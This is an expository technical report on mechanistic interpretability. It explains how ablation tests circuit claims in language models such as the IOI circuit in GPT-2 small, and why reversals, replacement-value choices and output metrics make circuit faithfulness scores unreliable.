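# Non-monotonic ablation effects and the reliability of circuit faithfulness metrics

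## What a circuit claim says and how ablation tests it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers who study language models this way often claim to have found a *circuit*, a small part of the network that produces one particular behaviour. They usually test the claim by *ablation*, which means running the model again with the outputs of some of its parts replaced by stand-in values and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

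Ablation results can look paradoxical because ablating more of a model can restore a behaviour that a smaller ablation removed. Consider a hypothetical model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", scoring it 2 points above "Rome". Part A adds 3 points to this lead, part B subtracts 2, and the rest of the model adds 1. Overwriting A's output puts "Rome" ahead by 1 point, so the model answers "Rome". Overwriting B's output as well puts "Paris" back ahead by 1 point, and the model answers "Paris" again. A researcher who ablated only A would report that the behaviour collapses without it, while one who ablated A and B together would report that the pair accounts for half the lead, and both measurements would be correct.

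### The transformer as a graph

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as a *residual stream*, a shared channel that every component reads from and adds to. The components are of two main kinds. Attention heads move information between positions: a head gives each position up to its own a weight (it "attends" to those with large weights) and adds a transformed copy of what it finds there. MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the information at a single position. Since every result goes in by addition, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

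$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the heads in layer $k$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it this way, leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale the stream before a component reads it. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into a *logit*, a raw score, for each token in the vocabulary.

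Although the components' outputs are added together in the residual stream, their effects on the answer don't necessarily add up. A late head reads a stream that already contains the early heads' output, so ablating an early head also changes what the late heads compute. The Paris example was simpler because its three parts acted independently.

Researchers can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLP layers or neurons. Each node has an edge to every later node, because any node can receive the output of any earlier one. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that ablating a node changes the input to everything downstream, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one downstream node. In this report, "component" means any node or edge that a researcher can ablate.

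### The standard example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit, which is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit's task is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

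Prompts like these, which call for the behaviour, are *clean* prompts. A *corrupted* prompt is a similar prompt changed so that the right answer differs or disappears. For IOI, the usual corruption fills the same template with three unrelated names (Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers), so no name is the right answer. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template, which preserves information about the grammar but removes the information that one particular name occurred twice.

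They measured performance mainly by the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, and the model gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The measure ignores how likely the model is to produce some other word, and the average probability of the right name is only 49%.

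A person could solve the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure. They found these heads by working backwards, looking first for heads whose output directly changes the logit difference, then for heads that feed those, and so on.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
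|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down where it stood |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to attend to "went", which gives a second signal that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
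| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take on the name movers' role when those are ablated |

The negative name movers correspond to B in this model. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes, but did not test this.

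When Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, the average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's. This is a gap of 13%, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. That figure depends on the ablation procedure as well as on the heads. They left the MLP layers running, so the claim is that these heads suffice *given* working MLPs. When they ablated all MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

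### Performance as a function of the intact components

One piece of notation covers all the tests. Let $N$ be the set of components under study, which for IOI means the attention heads. For any subset $S$ of $N$, let $v(S)$ be the average performance when the components in $S$ run normally and the rest of $N$ takes its stand-in values. Four values of this function come up constantly:

- $v(N)$ is the full model, 3.56 for IOI.
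- $v(\varnothing)$ is the *empty circuit*, with every component under study ablated.
- $v(C)$ is the *circuit-only run*: the circuit $C$ is intact and everything else in $N$ is ablated.
- $v(N \setminus C)$ is the *circuit-removed run*: the circuit is ablated and everything else is intact.

In the Paris model, $N$ is {A, B, R}, where R is the rest of the model. The values are $v(N) = 2$, $v(\{B, R\}) = -1$, $v(\{R\}) = 1$ and $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The function $v$ depends on the prompts, the performance measure and the stand-in values, so two values of $v$ are comparable only when all three match.

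For a handful of components, one can measure the whole function. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this for ten of the IOI heads, running all 1,024 subsets in about 21 minutes on a single processor. Each additional head doubles the work, so the full set of 26 would take more than two and a half years at the same pace. Published circuit evaluations therefore test only a few chosen subsets.

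### What a circuit has to satisfy

A circuit is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour by itself and *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. The circuit-only run tests the first and the circuit-removed run the second. In the notation above, the scores that Barez and colleagues propose are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{v(C)}{v(N)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{v(N \setminus C)}{v(N)}.$$

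Neither has to lie between 0 and 1. The one-part circuit {A} in the Paris model gets 1.5 on both, because A alone outperforms the whole model and the model without A prefers the wrong answer. (For single activations, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) ties the same two words to direction: corrupting a clean run tests necessity, restoring clean activations in a corrupted run tests sufficiency.)

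*Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit-only run reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues measure it by the gap $|v(N) - v(C)|$, which penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Definitions vary, so readers of published scores need to check which one applies. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit often counts as faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. This report uses Wang and colleagues' narrower sense from here on, so a faithful circuit can still fail the necessity test.

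Their reason for wanting more than faithfulness is a toy model with two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough to produce the answer (a logical OR). $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, yet it is only half of what the model uses. *Completeness* is meant to catch this. A circuit is complete if it and the model still match after the same parts go missing from both, that is, if

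$$|v(C \setminus K) - v(N \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of $C$. Put $C = C_1$ and remove all of it. Nothing remains of the circuit, while the model carries on with $C_2$, and the gap is large. The word "every" makes this a demanding criterion: 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled some of them, and their own circuit failed on the hardest ones they found. (Barez and colleagues use "completeness" more loosely, for the share of the behaviour that the identified components account for.)

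*Minimality* guards against the opposite fault, a circuit with idle parts. Ablating each component once and looking for a drop would not do, because in the OR model no single ablation changes anything. Wang and colleagues therefore ask whether, for each component $c$ of the circuit, there is *some* set $K$ of other circuit components such that ablating $c$ on top of $K$ makes a difference:

$$|v(C \setminus (K \cup \{c\})) - v(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

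For a component of $C_1$, the right choice of $K$ is $C_2$, because the behavior depends entirely on $C_1$ once $C_2$ is removed. Every head in the IOI circuit passed with a change of at least 1% of the full logit difference, which is a low threshold.

### Monotonicity, reversals and non-additive effects

Behind most readings of an ablation score lies the assumption that more of the model means better performance. Formally, $v$ is *monotone* if

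$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; v(S) \le v(T).$$

A *reversal*, or non-monotonic effect, breaks this rule because ablating more does less damage. The Paris model has one, since {R} scores 1 and the larger set {B, R} scores −1.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a pass-or-fail faithfulness test monotonic if a circuit that passes still passes after one adds components to it. (If $v$ is monotone, a test of whether $v(S)$ lies within some tolerance of $v(N)$ is monotonic too, because adding components can only move the score up towards $v(N)$.) Their toy network, a cleaner version of the opening puzzle, takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should output $x_2$. It combines its parts by exclusive-or, an operation in which two copies of the same bit cancel. One circuit in this network has three parts, one carrying $x_2$ and two carrying $x_1$. The copies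 of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is right on all four possible inputs. Deleting any one part leaves the output right on only two of the four, but deleting both copies of $x_1$ leaves it right on all four.

This case is a problem for finding circuits by pruning. The standard greedy method deletes a component whenever the remaining circuit still passes the test, and here it stops at three components although one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that when the test is monotonic, the greedy method always ends in a circuit from which no group of components can be removed, but this guarantee is lost without monotonicity. They therefore distinguish four increasingly strict standards for calling a circuit "minimal": (1) at least one component is indispensable, (2) every single component is indispensable, (3) no group of components can be removed, and (4) no smaller faithful circuit exists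 anywhere in the model. The three-component circuit meets the second standard but not the third.

Real circuits show reversals too. Wang and colleagues list the values used in their minimality test. When the three name movers are ablated one after another from the circuit-only run, the logit difference falls from 2.62 to 2.26, then to 1.91, then rises to 2.11. (The list starts from a lower value than the 3.10 used to calculate the 87%, so the two sets of numbers should not be mixed.) The third name mover passed the test because of that rise. The formula takes an absolute value, so a rise of 0.20 counts the same as a fall of 0.20.

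A reversal is distinct from a *non-additive* effect, in which the damage from a joint ablation differs from the sum of the separate damages. Neither implies the other. In the Paris model, ablating A lowers the score by 3 points, ablating B raises it by 2, and ablating both lowers it by 1. The effects add exactly, but there is still a reversal because B is an *opposing component*, meaning that it lowers the score for the right answer in the intact model.

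*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports figures from the IOI circuit that show the converse, strong non-additivity without a reversal. On its prompts, ablating the three name movers lowers the margin between the names by only 0.28 from an intact value of 2.57. Ablating the eight backup heads as well increases the drop to 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 sum of the eleven heads' separate effects. The exclusive-or circuit shows both non-additivity and a reversal, since deleting either copy of $x_1$ alone makes two of the four answers wrong, but deleting both copies leaves all four right.

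Single ablations expose only one of these causes. Ablating B alone raises the lead in the Paris model from 2 to 4, a clear sign that something works against the answer. In the exclusive-or circuit, deleting any one part hurts performance, and only a joint deletion shows that two of the three parts were unnecessary.

### Three meanings of "partial ablation"

This literature uses "partial ablation" in three unrelated senses. One is ablating some members of a group but not others, such as A but not B. Another is ablating by degrees, which moves an activation part of the way to its replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, do this on a scale from +1 (the clean activation) through 0 (a neutral midpoint) to −1 (the activation from a partner prompt with the opposite answer).

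The third sense concerns the stand-in value. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation *total* if this value is statistically independent of the current input, and *partial* if the value may depend on that input. Replacing an activation with zero, an average, or the activation from a randomly drawn prompt is total ablation. Adding noise to the original activation is partial ablation. So is substituting the activation from a corrupted version of the same prompt, because the corrupted version shares most of its words with the clean prompt and may carry useful information about it.

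An ablation can be partial in more than one sense. Overwriting two of the four S-inhibition heads with activations from a corrupted version of the same sentence is partial in the first and third senses and complete in the second. We call the first sense *subset ablation*, the second *graded ablation*, and the third *input-dependent replacement value*. "Replacement value" (or "baseline") is the usual term for what we have called a "stand-in value" so far. "Ablation" by itself includes what Wang and colleagues call a knockout, and also activation patching when its purpose is to remove information.

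## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

The instruction "ablate everything outside the circuit" leaves most of the experiment unspecified. Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher still has to make: the granularity (how finely to divide the model); whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths; the replacement value; the token positions; the direction (damaging a clean run or repairing a corrupted one); and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made all the same choices. Some of these choices follow from what the researcher claims about the circuit, but the replacement value, which causes the most trouble, usually doesn't.

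### Which parts, and where in the sentence

The size of the parts in a circuit limits what a researcher can claim. Someone who treats each MLP layer as one part can conclude that the layer matters, but not which of its computations do, because keeping the layer keeps everything it computes. Researchers have built circuits from whole layers, attention heads, single neurons and directions within an activation. Many also split a head's input into a query and a key, which together determine where the head attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. Li and Janson count a total of 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, and 32,491 edges when inputs are split this way.

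Whether a circuit is specific to its task can depend on how finely the model is divided into components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters, once from heads and MLP layers and once from individual MLP neurons. With heads and layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. (A second extraction method gave 5.4 and 26.8.) The head-and-layer circuits mattered for most tasks, but they were largely the same from task to task.

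Testing a claim about edges by ablating nodes leaves in place connections that the claim excludes. For example, Wang and colleagues' diagram of the IOI circuit has no edge from the previous token heads to the name movers. A node-level test keeps that connection because the heads at both ends are in the circuit, while an edge-level test cuts it.

Paths are a finer unit of ablation than edges. Suppose the hypothesis is that head B carries one signal along A→B→C and another along E→B→D. Keeping those four edges also keeps A→B→D, which is not one of the hypothesized routes. To separate the routes, a researcher has to run a copy of B for each of them. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their experiments.

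Token positions raise a similar issue. The duplicate token heads act at the second "John", so a position-specific test ablates them at every other position. A test that ignores positions leaves them intact throughout the sentence and therefore checks a weaker claim. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation must match the circuit as specified, with edge ablation for a circuit defined by edges and position-specific ablation for one defined by positions.

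Direction and set combine into four experiments:

| Starting run | Intervention | Result if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore clean activations in the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore clean activations outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

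The two experiments on clean prompts are the circuit-only and circuit-removed runs. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run differs from the circuit-only run, even though both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings. A restored head sends its clean output to later components outside the circuit, which can process it and pass it on. In the circuit-only run, those outside components stay fixed at their replacement values. A restoration can therefore succeed partly because of components outside the circuit.

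### Zeros, means, other prompts and noise

It helps to split an activation into two parts. For a prompt $x$, write

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the component's average over some reference set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is this prompt's deviation from it. For a late head on IOI sentences, $\mu$ might encode "a name comes next" and $\delta(x)$ "the repeated name is John". The usual replacement values treat the two parts differently.

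| Replacement | Value passed on | What it removes | What it preserves | Reference prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Both parts | Nothing | None |
| Mean | $\mu$ | Whatever varies across the reference set | Whatever is constant across it | The set to average over |
| Resampling | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | The prompt's own deviation | Whatever $x$ and $x'$ share | A source of other prompts $x'$ |
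| Added noise | $a(x) + \varepsilon$ | More as the noise grows | A blurred version of both parts | Only to set the noise level |
| Optimal constant | $a^*$ | Whatever varies across the task prompts | Whatever the constant encodes | Prompts to train it on |

**Zero ablation** is popular because it needs no data, but zero is an arbitrary value for most components. The later layers were trained with $\mu$ arriving on every prompt, so removing it can break computations unrelated to the task. As a result, a head that outputs the same vector for every input can look essential. Li and Janson note an exception for models trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. These models have learned to treat a zero as a missing activation. Dropout also encourages the model to spread each computation over many components, which makes circuits harder to isolate. Even when zeroing a component,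 Li and Janson leave its activation at the first position unchanged. That position holds a padding token, which is identical in every prompt, and heads often attend to it when nothing elsewhere is relevant.

**Mean ablation** keeps $\mu$, so it preserves processing that isn't specific to a particular prompt. The researcher has to decide which prompts to average over and whether to average each position separately. Separate averages over sentences with the same template preserve the grammar, as in Wang and colleagues' test, but they can also leak information about individual prompts. If only one prompt in the set reaches position 20, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

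**Resampling** inserts an activation that the model produced on a different prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats a circuit's accuracy under resampling as an upper bound on what it could do alone. This makes sense for shared information, because the inserted activation still carries everything the two prompts have in common. But the inserted deviation $\delta(x')$ can also lower the score. Miller and colleagues' clearest case is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a mid-sized open language model, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. They report 33% accuracy under mean ablation, which is chance level, and 0% under resampling, because the other athlete's activations pushed the model towards the wrong sport.

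Resampling also requires the two prompts to line up. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more word than "Paris is a city in the country of", so every activation after "is" comes from the wrong word. Li and Janson found that random resampling did relatively little damage on Greater-Than, a task where the model has to complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Greater-Than prompts all share one template, while IOI has many, and the damage on IOI was much larger. A matched corrupted prompt avoids most of the misalignment, but someone has to design the matching for each task, and some behaviours have no good match.

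**Noise** can be added to an activation or replace it entirely. In causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, researchers add random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the words naming the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". This lets some information through. In Li and Janson's tests on GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the subject with a trained constant lowered it to 8.7%. In one of its comparisons, *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead replaces the activation with a random one drawn using the component's usual mean and spread, which removes everything specific to the prompt.

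### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson argue for **optimal ablation** by first asking how well the model could have done without a given component. A replacement value can hurt performance in two ways, and only the first reflects the component's importance. *Deletion* removes information that the model needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different prompt or leaves it with contradictory signals.

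They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the researcher removes that component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

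To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of output probabilities match. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a random prompt cannot do less damage than $a^*$, the value that minimizes $g$. Zero and mean ablation each give $g(a)$ for one particular $a$, and resampling gives an average of $g(a)$ over many values of $a$, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Like these methods, $a^*$ carries no information about the individual prompt, so any damage they do beyond $g(a^*)$ must come from spoofing. The proof does not cover matched corrupted prompts, which can do less damage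 than $a^*$ by leaking useful information about $x$.

No formula gives $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean would already be optimal if the rest of the model were linear in the activation and the loss were squared error. For the median head or MLP layer on IOI, ablating with the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage from a typical single-component ablation.

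The same holds for circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits that Li and Janson found under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under matched corrupted prompts, 62% lower than under means and 88% lower than under resampling. They also compared circuits that researchers had worked out by hand with circuits from an automated search. Under the other replacement values, the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the manual one on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of equal size had only 29% lower loss on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because the manual circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model and ought to score well, but this is convincing only to readers who already trust the manual circuits.

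The main objection is that an optimised constant may help the model do the task, rather than just avoid disrupting it. If the right answer to 80% of the prompts were "yes", a constant that pushed the model towards "yes" would lower the loss even if the circuit did nothing. Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation might activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task, though they doubt that models contain many of these. They also use the same constant for all the ablated edges out of a component, because separate constants could add computing capacity.

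The training objective also matters. Li and Janson train the constant to match the full model's output, including its mistakes, so making the circuit more accurate than the model doesn't lower the training loss. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, trains the constant on the ordinary language-modelling loss, which measures how well the model predicts the actual next word. A constant that corrects the full model's mistakes lowers that loss.

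*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) provides some evidence by checking whether circuits reproduce the model's errors. In its version of IOI the only possible answers are the two names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right answer. The manual IOI circuit gave the right answer on 85% of the model's errors with plain means and on 90% with constants trained on the full model's output, so optimisation explains a few points of the discrepancy at most. The missing heads explain most of it, since adding omitted heads at selected positions raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75% under mean ablation. The worry remains reasonable, and this is a simple way to check it.

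### The IOI circuit under other choices

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by edges and token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes at specific positions. They replaced each ablated node's output with its mean over three-name sentences, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time. Their scores on the same measure vary greatly from prompt to prompt.

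Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With mean ablation at specific positions, the average was close to 150% and the median well over 100%. This is uncomfortable because that variant most closely matches what Wang and colleagues hypothesised. The isolated circuit gives the correct name a larger advantage than the whole model does, so it reproduces the model less closely than the 87% suggested. Cutting more connections also improved performance instead of reducing it, so the connections between the circuit's heads that the hypothesis leaves out must, on balance, have been lowering the score.

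Switching from means to resampling lowered the scores, although both methods drew on the same three-name sentences. The drop was statistically significant for nodes ($p = 0.00001$) but not for edges. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the empty circuit and 1 is the full model, the manual circuit scored 0.956 with means, 0.906 with optimal constants and 0.644 with resampling.

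Using all positions instead of specific ones also lowered scores. This is odd if, as seems likely, ignoring positions leaves the circuit's heads intact throughout the sentence, because then the run that keeps more of the model scores lower. The result does not generalise. For a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions, Miller and colleagues got a much lower score when they did distinguish positions.

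The score rose as more three-name sentences were included in the mean. Averaging about four reproduced the published 87%, and Miller and colleagues suspect that the original code divided the requested number of sentences among the templates, leaving few for each. They attribute the lower scores from small sets to traces of particular names that remain in the mean and push the model towards particular wrong answers.

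The split into $\mu$ and $\delta$ makes this precise. The average over $n$ random prompts is

$$\mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta(x_i),$$

and the leftover term typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 1$ this is simply resampling. A mean over few prompts therefore lies somewhere between resampling and true mean ablation, and it makes sense that its score does too. Anyone who reports a mean-ablation score should increase the averaging set until the score stops moving.

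### A compiled model with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which of these scores is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of its programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "xaxx" the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

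The computation uses only one MLP layer and one attention head. The MLP layer marks which characters are "x", and the head averages those marks over the characters up to the current one. To do this, the head needs each character's position, which it gets over an edge directly from the input. The input also contains the characters themselves, but the head uses only the positions from this edge.

Whether the edge counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation method. Under resampling it does not, because the third character of any other prompt is also in position 3, so the replacement gives the head the same positional information and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes that information, so the head can no longer tell which characters came earlier, the output is wrong, and the edge counts as indispensable. Mean ablation could give either result, because averages taken separately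 at each position preserve the positional information, while a single average over all positions destroys it.

The difference had already misled people. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced a widely used search algorithm called ACDC, tested it and two other algorithms on X-Proportion and a second compiled program. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, but the algorithms searched by resampling, and all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues took the edges needed under resampling as the correct answer instead, all three recovered it perfectly. (They also changed two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes, so the replacement value does not get all the credit.)

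### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name, and mean ablation if the circuit only has to pick the right name once the model is about to produce one.

A reader of Miller and colleagues' online summary objected that this contrast between mean and zero ablation is badly drawn. A mean over IOI sentences preserves the information that a name comes next. A mean over ordinary web text does not, so it should work as well as zero ablation for finding the mechanism that decides to output a name. "Mean ablation" is therefore undefined until one specifies the distribution. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise. The correction shifts the decision from the type of replacement to the choice of reference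 prompts, because the replacement preserves whatever those prompts have in common and the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

Another reader objected that a sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, and the researchers replied that this was their point. That seems right for X-Proportion. Whether the circuit has to supply the positions depends on what one wants explained, and no experiment can settle it.

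But the slogan doesn't explain all of their results. Mean ablation and resampling over the same three-name sentences are meant to remove the same information, as are a mean over four sentences and a mean over a hundred. The task is the same in each pair, yet the scores differ. Li and Janson's distinction explains these cases better, because the methods in each pair delete the same things but spoof to different degrees. When scores differ between two reference distributions, the two tests may have required different mechanisms. But a difference that comes only from how a value is drawn from one distribution is a measurement artefact, which researchers should try to reduce.

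### The case for a default

The strongest argument for one standard replacement value comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI team trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, then searched for the smallest set of neurons and other fine-grained parts that could do a task. They replaced every other part with its mean over the whole training distribution.

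Their main reason is completeness. In one of their tasks, the model has to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each matched pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them preserves the name, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Replacing activations with their mean over all kinds of code removes the name, so the circuit has to include the part that copies it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores much more easily by swapping activations within pairs, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

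They also answer the standard objections to using means. One is that a mean may be a value the component never takes. They argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on parts they consider irrelevant, and that an unnatural value should then hurt far more often than it helps. Means may also remove variation that the model needs, so they ablated the circuit itself and confirmed that performance collapsed. They concede that substituting random activations from the training distribution would be a stricter test, and one that was much harder for their circuits to pass.

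The weak point is "more often than it helps". That is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but a search tries a huge number of circuits and keeps the ones that score well, including any that benefit from a lucky combination of replacement values. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of this work, altered a task in which the model continues a sentence with "he" or "she", so that the "correct" words became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the real task.

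That experiment used zero ablation, so it doesn't directly refute the case for mean ablation. The author had switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, and later wrote that mean ablation might have been more faithful. A commenter argued that the problem affects both methods, because with enough parts to ablate, one can find a set whose effects cancel in just the right way. The commenter proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them, so that a circuit cannot depend on one such cancellation.

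### How much the choice matters

Recent results disagree about how much the choice of replacement value matters, and much of the disagreement may reflect how much of the model each test ablates. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by substituting activations from corrupted prompts, then retested some of them with means. On the Python documentation task, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that withstood other replacement values generally kept most of the model's edges, which fits the idea that sensitivity grows with the number of ablated edges. Zhang and colleagues' IOI results also fit this idea. When they switched from means to resampling, a 6,498-edge circuit's score fell from 0.987 to 0.905, while the 26-head manual circuit's fell from 0.956 to 0.644.

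Li and Subramani report the most reassuring result. They repeated their main zero-ablation experiments using means over corrupted prompts instead. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the extraction method. Their necessity score, which measures the extra damage from ablating the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and type, changed little on average. It rose from 0.56 to 0.59 for one kind of head-and-layer circuit and fell from 0.50 to 0.45 for one kind of neuron circuit. Individual cases changed more. For example, one neuron-circuit average for a Llama model fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

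These are circuit-removed tests, however, which ablate a small part of the model and leave the rest running. A circuit-only test ablates everything else, so nearly all of the circuit's inputs are replacement values. The agreement Li and Subramani found is therefore good evidence that necessity results can hold when the baseline changes, but much weaker evidence that faithfulness scores can. Even the ranking of circuits can change with the baseline. On Greater-Than, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness gave the higher score to the worse of two candidate circuits 4.4% of the time under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation.

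A better replacement value also can't fix a test that ablates the wrong set of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tried to identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit by ablating heads one at a time. It scored each ranking by the chance that a real backup head ranks above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is guessing. Single-head ablation scored 0.60 with zeros as the replacement, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with Gaussian draws and 0.75 with means. The paper's own method, which measures each head's effect after the primary heads have been ablated, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements.

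## Turning the outputs into a score

An ablated run gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, on every prompt. To get a single faithfulness score, a researcher has to choose an output metric, put it on a scale and average over the prompts. Benchmarks that compare circuit-finding methods also average over circuits of different sizes. Any of these steps can change which circuit looks better, even if the ablation stays the same.

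### What the metric measures

Most studies use one of four metrics: logit difference, KL divergence from the full model's output, *probability difference* (the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones) or accuracy (the share of prompts on which the right answer comes first).

They can disagree about the same pair of circuits. Suppose that only three words can follow the IOI sentence, and that two circuits give these probabilities:

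| | "Mary" | "John" | "them" | Logit difference | Probability difference | KL from full model | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 3.22 | 0.48 | 0 | Mary |
| Circuit P | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.896 | 3.22 | 0.10 | 0.54 | them |
| Circuit Q | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Mary |

By logit difference, P is perfect and Q recovers only 34% of the model's preference. The other three metrics favour Q. P keeps the 25-to-1 ratio between the names but rarely produces either one, while Q produces names but is worse at distinguishing between them. If the claim is only about choosing between the two names, logit difference is the right metric and P is the better circuit.

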